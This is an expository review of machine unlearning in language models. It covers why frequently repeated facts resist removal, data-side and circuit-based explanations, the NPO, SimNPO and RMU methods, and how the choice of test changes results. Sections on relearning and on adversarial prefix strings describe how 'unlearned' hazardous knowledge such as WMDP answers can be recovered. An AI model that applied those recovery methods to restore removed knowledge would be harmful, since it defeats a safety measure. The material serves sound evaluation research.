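# Why some memorized facts resist unlearning: explanations from the training data and from the model's internals

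## Unlearning and the two explanations of its failures

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some chosen part of the data, without the expense of retraining from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but a language model that has memorized someone's details can keep repeating them. Developers have since tried unlearning on copyrighted books and hazardous technical knowledge.

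Suppose an engineer wants to remove two facts from a language model: the capital of a large country, and the employer of a person whom very few web pages mention. She runs the same algorithm on both, with the same settings and number of steps. The model will probably forget the employer but retain the capital at least in part. It may stop giving the capital in reply to a direct question but still rate it as true when asked to judge it in another prompt. This example combines two experiments from *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025), which never compares a capital with an employer in a single run. The researchers unlearned capitals from OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public, and employers from small models that they had trained on invented biographies. In both experiments, facts repeated more often in the training text were harder to remove.

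*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formulation, which starts from a model trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f$ is the part of $D$ whose influence is to be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ is everything else. Unlearning aims to make the model behave like the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Training that reference is impractical for a large language model, so researchers often work on benchmarks where it is easy to train. The most common is TOFU, a set of question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Its "retrained" model is an ordinary pretrained model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept.

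The retrained reference can still answer some questions about the forget set, by guessing or by inferring from the data that remains. On MUSE, a benchmark that includes news articles, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a knowledge score on the forget set of 62.9 for the original model and 33.3 for the retrained reference. One crude unlearning method brought this score to zero, below the target of 33.3, but it also brought the score on retained articles to zero. An engineer can remove any fact by damaging the model enough, so a fact's resistance should be measured as how much of it survives a given procedure at a given loss of retained knowledge.

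In practice, the retain set is usually a small sample of the data to be kept, or a stand-in for it. The forget set is often a stand-in too. When Krishnan and colleagues made a model unlearn a person's employer, they ran the algorithm on questions about the person that were not in the training data, rather than on the biographies that had taught the model the fact.

### The standard methods

Most methods for language models minimize a sum of two losses, one for each set:

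$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the response. The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily damage to retained knowledge counts. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is nearly always the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of the response given the prompt. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

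Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective on the forget set. It minimizes the forget loss $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the plain version has no retain term. This loss has no lower limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the update from an example stays about the same size even after the model has forgotten it, and the weights keep drifting. Language models undergo what they call catastrophic collapse, in which usefulness falls to zero within a short run and the output turns to gibberish.

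GradDiff, short for gradient difference, keeps the same forget loss and adds the retain loss. This slows the damage, but the forget loss still has no lower bound.

NPO, or negative preference optimization, does. Zhang and colleagues took it from a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

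In this formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning (not the retrained reference), and $\beta$ is a hyperparameter. The NPO gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. This weight starts at 1, when the two models are the same, and shrinks toward zero as the response becomes improbable, so examples the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on its parameters. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

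SimNPO drops the comparison with the starting model and divides by the length of the response, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a margin that users normally set to zero. Fan and colleagues proposed the change because NPO scores only the relative fall in probability. A response that began as a near-certainty and one that began as a weak guess count alike, though the first has much further to go before the model resembles one that never saw it.

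NPO and SimNPO are forget losses, and papers run them both with and without a retain term, so readers can't tell from the method name alone how much protection the retained data had. Fan and colleagues include a retain term with both. On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, their general utility score falls from 0.62 to 0.00 after gradient ascent, 0.56 after GradDiff, 0.57 after NPO and 0.58 after SimNPO.

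### The data or the model

One explanation of why unlearning removes the employer but not the capital is based on the training data. In the simplest version, from Krishnan and colleagues, the more often a fact appears in the training text, the stronger the model's "belief" in it and the harder it is to remove. Other versions attribute resistance to how strongly the model memorized the example, or to how closely the forget set resembles the retain set, which contains what must be kept. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Hard Can It Be?* that in the limiting case, where the two sets are identical, no algorithm can raise the loss on one and hold it down on the other. If a data-side explanation is right, someone with access to the corpus could predict much of the resistance by counting and comparing texts, before looking inside the model.

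The other explanation is based on the trained model. The contrast in this form comes from Cheng, Chen and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (January 2026), published that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*. They write that earlier work largely treated difficulty as a matter of the training data, citing Krishnan and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues on image classifiers as examples. In their view, differences in difficulty also reflect mechanisms inside the model that "encode and protect" memorized information.

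Cheng and colleagues use "mechanisms" to mean circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a given output. They report that facts that are easy to unlearn depend on short paths through the early and middle layers, with a few connections accounting for much of the effect. Hard facts depend on longer paths that run close to the output and spread over many connections. If that is right, it would explain why hard facts resist unlearning. A small change to the weights can break a compact path, but breaking a diffuse one takes many coordinated changes, each of which may disturb something else. The researchers use this idea in a score, CUD, that rates a fact's difficulty before unlearning begins.

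The two explanations overlap more than their names suggest. Cheng and colleagues say that difficulty is "not only" a data-side phenomenon, so they add a cause without rejecting the existing ones. The work they call data-side also already refers to the model. A "belief" is a state of the model, and Cheng and colleagues describe the overlap that Zhao and colleagues studied as entanglement in embedding space, which can only be measured with a trained network. Circuits, in turn, result from training on data.

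Stronger versions of the two views still disagree, though neither team quite asserts them. A strict data-side theorist would say that once we know how often a fact appeared in training and what it appeared alongside, examining the model's internals won't help predict how strongly it resists unlearning. A strict model-side theorist would say that two facts with the same training record can still differ in resistance because of how the network happened to encode them. The disagreement matters in practice because most commercial models don't let outsiders search their training data, as Krishnan and colleagues could with OLMo, which they chose for that reason. An auditor who has only the weights would need the model-side measures to work.

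### From data to test

Both explanations pick out parts of one process. A developer collects data, and a training procedure presents the data in some order and produces weights. An unlearning algorithm then takes those weights, together with a forget set and perhaps some retain data, and produces new weights. At the end someone puts questions to the new model and scores the answers. In symbols:

$$\theta_0 = \text{Train}(D,\ \text{order},\ \text{settings}), \qquad \theta_u = \text{Unlearn}(\theta_0,\ D_f,\ D_r), \qquad \text{score} = \text{Test}(\theta_u)$$

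The training history appears only in the first expression. The unlearning algorithm has no record of whether the corpus stated a capital ten times or ten million times, so those repetitions can affect unlearning only through $\theta_0$. If someone copied a trained model's weights into a second model by hand, the same unlearning run would change both models in the same way.

There is a complication: text enters the process a second time, as the forget and retain examples that the algorithm works on. But it acts through the weights there too. Chen and colleagues make this explicit. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the loss on the forget data and the retain data, that is, the directions in weight space along which each loss rises fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the retain data changes the forget loss by approximately

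$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta\, (g_f \cdot g_r)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and a step that strengthens the retained text also strengthens the text to be forgotten. Chen and colleagues measure hardness by this product. They prove that for gradients of fixed length, the minimum damage to the retained text for a given amount of forgetting never falls as the product rises. Past a certain threshold, every small step that produces enough forgetting does some damage to the retained text. Similar texts tend to give a large product, but both gradients depend on the current weights, so the same pair of texts can be easy in one model and hard in another, and the product can change during a single unlearning run. The theorem covers one small step at a time and does not by itself predict the result of a long run.

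The order of the training data affects unlearning even when the content stays the same. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned five base models, with roughly one to fourteen billion parameters, on the same four datasets, one of which was later to be forgotten. They placed this forget set first, second, third or last, kept the other three in the same order, and ran the same unlearning procedure on every version. In thirteen of the fifteen combinations of base model and unlearning method, forgetting was slowest when the forget set had come last. For the smallest Llama model under gradient ascent, the average log probability of the targeted responses fell by 7.9 when the forget set had come first and by 0.18 when it had come last.

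Some of their models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began, so their weights differed in ways that the outputs did not show. Yu and colleagues conclude that the retrained reference is an ill-posed target for methods that use only gradients from the forget set, because the definition assumes that the collection of training data alone determines a model's behavior. Their result does not cover methods with a retain term. It also does not clearly favor either explanation. The content of the data was the same throughout, so a theory based on counts has trouble explaining the divergence, but a data-side theorist could fairly reply that recency is also a property of how the data was presented.

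A fact can also look resistant partly because the unlearning algorithm's loss function directs more of its updates to other examples. Fan and colleagues split the TOFU forget set by response length and, after unlearning with NPO, compared the model with the retrained reference on each half. The forget-quality score, where 1 means that a statistical test finds no difference from the reference, was 0.81 for the longer responses and 0.58 for the shorter ones. They attribute the gap to how NPO distributes its updates, and they try to correct it with SimNPO.

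A fact about a capital and a fact about an obscure employer differ at almost every point in this process. The corpus states the capital far more often and surrounds it with far more text that the model should keep. The circuits behind the two facts may also differ, and a test can ask about the capital in many more ways. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides the ingredients of unlearning into model, data and algorithm, and observes that earlier studies of entanglement had varied the data or the algorithm while holding the model fixed. Because several of these factors change together, a correlation between resistance and either frequency or circuits is not evidence against the other explanation. Frequency may well affect resistance by shaping the circuit, which statisticians call mediation. An experiment can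 at best establish which differences account for the differences in resistance, and how much the others still explain when one is held fixed.

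## How the test of forgetting changes which facts look resistant

To explain why a country's capital resists unlearning more than a person's employer does, researchers first have to measure how much of each fact the model retains. They can score the model's answers, look at the probability it gives the right answer, or reword the question. They can also compare the model with one retrained without the fact, or train it further and see whether the fact returns. These measures often disagree, so the choice of test can change which facts seem resistant.

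### Gone, suppressed or inferable

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and someone had trained the model in that world. If unlearning truly removes the fact, the final weights give no clue about which year was correct. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta_0$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

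$$I\big(U(\theta_0);\,Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can only estimate this indirectly for a language model.

A fact is suppressed when the weights still contain it but the model no longer produces it in normal use. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes suppression as a legitimate goal and a more practical one than thorough removal, because removal often means changing all of a model's parameters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods only suppress knowledge, which remains in the model's hidden states.

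The model may also be able to infer a fact from what it is allowed to keep. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. For example, general knowledge rules out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, but it can't determine whether the year was 1948 or 1949. A capital is easier to infer than an obscure person's employer, since the retained text may mention the city's parliament and embassies. The model could therefore still name the capital after unlearning, even if the algorithm had erased every direct trace of the fact. A retrained reference model could make the same inference, so this would not be a failure of unlearning.

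### Scoring the answers

The simplest test is to ask the model a question and check its answer. Papers that use TOFU often score the answer with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Asking directly shows whether the model still produces the fact in ordinary use, but ROUGE-L recall counts every word equally. If the reference is "The author lives in Lisbon", the wrong answer "The author lives in Porto" scores 0.8, while the correct answer "Lisbon" scores 0.2. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) documents both kinds of error on TOFU. A fact whose reference answer contains a lot of standard phrasing can therefore look more resistant than one with a short answer, regardless of what the model knows. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports similar errors on questions about real people and uses a second language model to judge the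 answers instead.

Multiple-choice accuracy avoids the wording problem, but a wrong choice can have several causes. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, including RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. The model chose the right option 28% of the time after NPO and 27% after RMU, while guessing among four options would give 25%. When the model had to answer in its own words, an automatic checker found the correct answer in 2% of replies after NPO and 16% after RMU, compared with 70% before unlearning. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, and the model wrote repeated nonsense in the paper's example, so it had lost more than the targeted knowledge.

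Answer probability can reveal knowledge that doesn't show in the model's first choice. If "Lisbon" drops from the model's first choice to its second, accuracy on that question falls to zero, but the probability of "Lisbon" may fall only from 0.5 to 0.4. However, researchers usually average probability over the whole answer, so a model can score high by predicting the words "The author lives in" without knowing where the author lives. Two related measures test for verbatim memory. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) defines exact memorization as the share of answer tokens (words or word fragments) that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens. Extraction strength is one minus the share of the answer that the model must see before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs four tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.6.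 Both measures can miss a fact that the model would state in different words.

All of these scores also depend on how the tester phrases the question. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rewording, or five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on unlearned material more than tenfold. Krishnan and colleagues also found a gap between question answering and text completion. Researchers can ask each question in several ways, but then they have to combine the results. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes the highest score over all the rewordings, whereas the protocol it adapts took the average. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one fact scores 1 on a single rewording out of ten and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.4 on all ten. The second fact looks more resistant if the scores are averaged (0.4 against 0.1), but the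 first looks more resistant if only the highest score counts (1 against 0.4).

Even the highest score covers only the questions the testers thought of. Rewording the questions may also exaggerate the effect of how often a fact appears in the training text. The text probably states a common fact in many ways, and if the engineer unlearns only one of them, a test with paraphrases has more chances to recover the fact.

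### Comparing with a retrained model

Comparing the unlearned model directly with the retrained reference accounts for inferable facts. Cheng and colleagues use ROUGE and also make this comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. Because retraining a large model is impractical, the comparison is mostly limited to facts that researchers added themselves, as in TOFU.

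Similar outputs can also hide differences inside the models. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a score for each fact that looks for these differences. They start with the full model, trained on everything, and record the log probability it gives to the words that name the fact. Then they replace its hidden state at one layer $l$ with the state from the retrained reference, and record how far the log probability falls, $\Delta_l^{\text{ref}}$. A fall of more than 0.05 marks a layer that encodes the fact. They repeat the swap with the unlearned model's state to get $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$. If unlearning has erased the fact at that layer, the second fall should be as large as the first. The Unlearning Depth Score combines the layers that encode the fact:

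$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}\cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

The clip keeps each ratio between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference.

Lee and colleagues compared this score with 19 others, using a design from *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025). They took 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts and 30 that had not, and checked how well each score separated the two groups. A separation of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also trained unlearned models on the forget set again and checked whether each score changed as much as it did for the retrained reference. On this second check, a result of 1 means an identical change.

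| Measure | Separation | Agreement when relearning |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Extraction strength | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.97 | 0.90 |

ROUGE did somewhat better in Dorna and colleagues' own run, with a separation of 0.79, but the groups still overlapped substantially. The depth score has an advantage because it uses a retrained reference, which most of the other measures lack. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on one small model and one benchmark. The comparison also rates how well a measure tells whole models apart, and a measure could do that well but rank individual facts badly.

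### Recovery after further training

In a recovery test, researchers train the unlearned model further and check whether the fact comes back. This can uncover suppressed knowledge that ordinary questions miss. But the extra training could teach the model the fact again, or teach it something that helps it guess.

Deeb and Roger tried to avoid this by using independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They unlearned a whole set in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Their recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a filtered version of WMDP. They compared runs that lowered retained accuracy by at most 5%.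 For GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers, the recovery rate was at least 88% on all three datasets, which means most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

The fourth dataset gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Guessing among four options gets 25% of the answers right, so a rate below 35% may be close to complete removal. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, so studies that use it may underestimate how strongly pretrained facts resist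 unlearning.

A fact that does not return under this test could still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that if an algorithm hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not recover the rest. Others worry that the test is too strict. In a discussion of Roger's accompanying essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a commenter imagined removing everything about Harry Potter so cleanly that it left a gap matching the removed knowledge, which a little related training would quickly fill. Roger replied that people trying to misuse the model might be able to exploit such a gap too.

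More recent work shows that the test itself can create the appearance of recovery. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had never learned the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. An increase after retraining is therefore weak evidence that facts survived unlearning, unless it is compared with the increase in a control model that never learned them.

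Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with tests that search for a string of text to place before the question. They estimate that one such string could carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the correct answers it produced. Scores also depended on the answer format. With one of these strings, a model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology questions when the researchers counted its most probable letter as its answer, and 26.3% when it wrote its own answer. They recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model.

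Recovery also depends on what the extra training data has in common with the forgotten facts. Earlier work with the BLUR benchmark had concluded that shared topic was the main factor. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, training on meaningless Latin filler brought back about as much as training on text about Harry Potter.

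Yoon and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment on TOFU. They made a model unlearn ten authors, retrained it, and tested whether it would again give those authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for different authors' full names, in wording close to the test questions. Similarity to the test questions, measured from 0 to 1 by the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names, while the second recovered names within a few updates. Only exact full names counted, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the recovery.

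Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less, so the names came back when retraining restored the phrasing. But the two retraining sets differ in more than syntax, because the second also covers the same kind of fact as the test. A further experiment partly answers this objection. When the team varied the wording of the forget questions before unlearning, without changing their meaning, retraining after 50 steps of unlearning no longer brought the names back. Two facts that are equally common in the corpus could therefore differ in apparent resistance because one forget set used a single template and the other used varied wording.

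The kind of further training can also change how algorithms rank. Fan, Wang and colleagues found that NPO generally held up better than RMU when they retrained on the forget data, but worse on multiple-choice accuracy when they trained on unrelated tasks. They compared methods rather than individual facts, but researchers who use only one kind of retraining could easily mistake an effect of that choice for an effect of the data or the circuits.

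### Equal damage to retained knowledge

A fact's resistance also depends on how much accuracy the unlearning removes from knowledge the model should keep. Suppose an engineer unlearns two facts in separate runs from the same starting model. Fact A is closely tied to knowledge the model should keep, and fact B is not. The invented figures below give the share of each fact that survives and the points of accuracy lost on the knowledge the model should keep.

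| Steps | A survives | Cost of A | B survives | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 4 points | 70% | 1 point |
| 100 | 20% | 12 points | 40% | 2 points |
| 200 | 5% | 25 points | 15% | 4 points |

After any fixed number of steps, more of B survives, so B looks more resistant. But if the engineer can accept a loss of only 4 points, she must stop after 50 steps for A and can run 200 for B, which leaves 60% of A and only 15% of B. A researcher who compared the facts at equal steps would try to explain why B is harder to unlearn, and might find a plausible reason in its training history or its circuit.

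Many experiments unlearn hundreds of facts in a single run and produce only one figure for the damage, so researchers can't tell which facts caused it. To compare facts at equal damage, they need to unlearn each fact, or at least each group of similar facts, in a separate run.

Fan, Wang and colleagues give a real example of a ranking that changes with the damage, though it again compares unlearning methods rather than facts. On MUSE's books, the knowledge score on the forget set was 2.1 after NPO and 24.4 after RMU. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the score rose to 30.3 for NPO and fell to 8.2 for RMU, so RMU now appeared to have erased more. But RMU's score on retained knowledge had also fallen from 59.6 to 25.8, so much of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage.

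Unequal damage to retained knowledge doesn't always undermine a result. Cheng and colleagues used their circuit score to select one hard and one easy forget set from TOFU, and ran the same four methods on both. Average unlearning efficacy, where higher means more forgetting, was 43.7 on the hard set and 61.1 on the easy one. Average retain scores were 64.3 and 68.0, so unlearning the hard set did more damage and still produced less forgetting. If gentler unlearning preserves more retained knowledge and forgets less, using it on the hard set to match the retain scores would widen the gap in forgetting. The unequal damage therefore probably doesn't explain the ranking of the two sets, though the size of the gap still depends on the test.

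Researchers need to measure damage as carefully as they measure forgetting. In Fan, Wang and colleagues' comparison, models unlearned with methods such as NPO kept about as much multiple-choice accuracy on general knowledge as models unlearned with RMU and similar methods, but did much worse on open-ended tests of instruction following and math. Two runs can therefore show equal damage on one retain test and very different damage on another. If a difference in resistance between common and rare facts, or between facts stored in compact and diffuse circuits, disappears when researchers match the damage, reword the forget set or change the algorithm, it comes from the procedure and doesn't need to be explained by the data or the model.

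## How often a fact appeared in training

To test whether repetition itself makes a fact hard to remove, researchers need to control how often a model reads the fact. Krishnan and colleagues did this by training small models on invented biographies. They also studied OLMo-7B, but because others had already trained it, they could only count the repetitions.

### Invented biographies

The researchers invented 10,000 people by drawing each one's name, pronoun, birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city at random from lists. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing one of 50 sentence templates for each fact. For example, one employer template uses "worked at" and another uses "built a career at". The program also wrote six questions about each person, such as which company the person worked for.

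Krishnan and colleagues put half of the people in the retain set. They divided the rest about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group and a utility group, which they used to measure damage to facts outside the forget and retain sets. Each person in the high-count group had ten biographies, which stated the same facts in newly drawn templates, and everyone else had one. The researchers trained the models on all the biographies but only on the retain group's questions. A model could therefore answer a question about anyone else only if it had learned the fact from a biography.

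The four models used the GPT-2 architecture, had between 20 and 210 million parameters, and made 100 passes over the data. By the end they completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions about people outside the retain set. They had learned the high-count facts sooner, but the groups scored about the same by the time unlearning began, so any gap on these tests after unlearning was not there before. Over the 100 passes, even a low-count biography appeared at least 100 times and the high-count facts at least 1,000 times, so the experiment doesn't show how a fact that appears only once would behave.

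The team then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, using only that group's questions, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". All three included a retain term, so the team's version of gradient ascent is close to what other papers call GradDiff.

Unlearning employers from the smallest model cut accuracy on the questions to below 20% for both groups, so frequency seemed to make no difference on that test. But when the model had to complete the employer from the start of a biography, it kept about 20 points more accuracy for the high-count group than for the low-count group. The algorithm had trained directly on the questions and pushed both groups close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show. It never trained on the completions, so accuracy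 on them had more room to differ.

The same pattern appeared for other kinds of facts, for SimNPO and for all four model sizes. Under gradient ascent, larger models had a wider gap between the two tests. Unlearning suppressed their answers to the questions more effectively, but the models could still complete more of the biographies.

Refusal training was the exception. Accuracy on completions never fell below 98% for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models, which had never seen the words "I don't know" in training, simply memorized them as a response to these questions. If so, refusal training left the facts almost untouched, so their frequency could make little difference to whether they survived.

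### Real facts in OLMo-7B

The second experiment used three sets of real facts: country capitals, book authors, and answers from ZSRE, a mixed set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. For each fact, the researchers counted how often its two parts, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. They sorted each set by this count into low, medium and high buckets, then had the model unlearn either the low or the high bucket, with the medium one as the retain set. The last column gives ratios of the medians.

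| Facts | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| ZSRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

They tested the model with reworded questions, and also showed it each question with its answer and measured the probability it assigned to "True". When general usefulness had fallen by the same amount, the model gave fewer correct answers about rare facts than about common ones. Matching the loss in this way rules out one of the misleading comparisons described in the previous section. Even when the model's answers about common facts got worse, its score on the true-or-false test stayed at 99% or above.

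The pattern was less uniform for books, the set with the smallest ratio. Krishnan and colleagues describe a clear advantage for rare books only on the generated answers with gradient ascent, and only on the true-or-false test with refusal training. But refusal training did show a frequency effect on capitals and ZSRE. This fits their explanation of the exception in the small models. Developers had already trained this version of OLMo to follow instructions, so its training data probably included phrases like "I don't know".

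The biography experiment supports a causal claim because the researchers chose which people would have ten biographies. They had drawn every fact at random, so the number of biographies was the only systematic difference between the high-count and low-count people. The OLMo experiment supports only an association because the researchers did not set the counts, such as the 28 million co-occurrences of China and Beijing. A famous capital also appears in more kinds of text, and the model can infer it from more of the facts it keeps. The name "Paris" is common in passages that have nothing to do with capitals, so a damaged model may be more likely to guess "Paris" than "Oranjestad", the capital of Aruba. Any of these differences could make a fact look more resistant even if the count itself had no effect.

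The counts are also imperfect. Shakespeare's authorship of *Othello* falls in the low bucket with a count of 128, presumably because the search used the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. The training data must mention Shakespeare and *Othello* far more often than that. Errors like this would normally make the difference between the buckets look smaller, so they probably don't explain the difference the researchers found.

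"Rare" is also relative to the kind of fact. The median capital in the low bucket has a count of 4,897, more than twice the median of about 1,940 for ZSRE's medium bucket. Krishnan and colleagues compared buckets only within each set, so their results don't establish a count above which facts become hard to unlearn, or whether a rare capital would be harder to unlearn than a fairly common fact of another kind.

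### Count and variety of wording

The biography experiment separates repetition from fame but not from variety of wording. The researchers redrew the templates for each extra biography, so a low-count person's employer appeared in a single sentence that the model read on every pass, while a high-count person's employer appeared in as many as ten different sentences. Either the number of repetitions or the variety of wording could have produced the 20-point gap. The completion test also used newly drawn templates, and a model that has learned a fact in ten wordings may handle an eleventh better, especially after unlearning has weakened the fact.

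Experiments on fine-tuned models suggest that variety has the opposite effect. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models invented facts using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. The facts came from an extended version of TOFU and a set of 862 facts about 100 fictitious people. They then unlearned some of the facts, either by gradient ascent or by training a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracting the resulting change from the original weights.

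The paraphrases helped the models learn the facts in a more general way. For Llama 2 7B on the first dataset, the average probability of the right words in a new wording was 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single descriptions. On the training sentences, the two versions were about equal, at 0.92 and 0.95. Wu and colleagues found that the paraphrases also improved the trade-off between forgetting and retention, both on the original sentences and on new wordings, although one might expect better-learned facts to be harder to remove. One of their measures divides every score by its starting value, so a model isn't penalized for having learned the facts better.

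If variety also makes facts easier to unlearn in models trained from scratch, repetition alone would have produced a gap of more than 20 points in the biography experiment. But with the same number of passes, the experiment with three descriptions would also have increased both repetition and variety, and there the combination made unlearning easier. The two studies also differ in their models, their tests and the stage at which the facts were taught, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results. A direct test would add a group of people with ten identical copies of one biography. Comparing them with people who have one copy would show the effect of repetition, and comparing them with people who have ten wordings would show the effect of variety.

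Wu and colleagues also found single facts harder to remove when the training text had combined them in one passage with facts the model should keep. Real web pages usually combine facts this way. The mix may differ between famous and obscure subjects, so it is another way, besides their counts, that the buckets of OLMo facts could differ.

### Popular and rare facts

When researchers can't search the training data, they often estimate a fact's frequency from the popularity of its subject. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built the UNLamb benchmark from 11,600 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database, and described it in a student research workshop paper, *The Silence of the Facts*. They ranked the facts by monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Each forget set contains either the most popular or the least popular 5%, 10% or 15% of the facts.

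Before unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on all of the facts so that it would know the rare ones too. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with the 10% forget sets. Each score is ROUGE-L recall, so a lower score on the forget set means more forgetting, and a higher score on the retain set means less damage.

| Method | Rare facts: forget score | Rare facts: retain score | Popular facts: forget score | Popular facts: retain score |
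|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are markedly harder to unlearn, but their results are mixed. Gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but also did more damage. GradDiff left the popular facts intact but did no damage, so it may have needed stronger settings. RMU is the only method in the table for which popular facts clearly look harder to unlearn, since more of them survived and the retain score was slightly lower.

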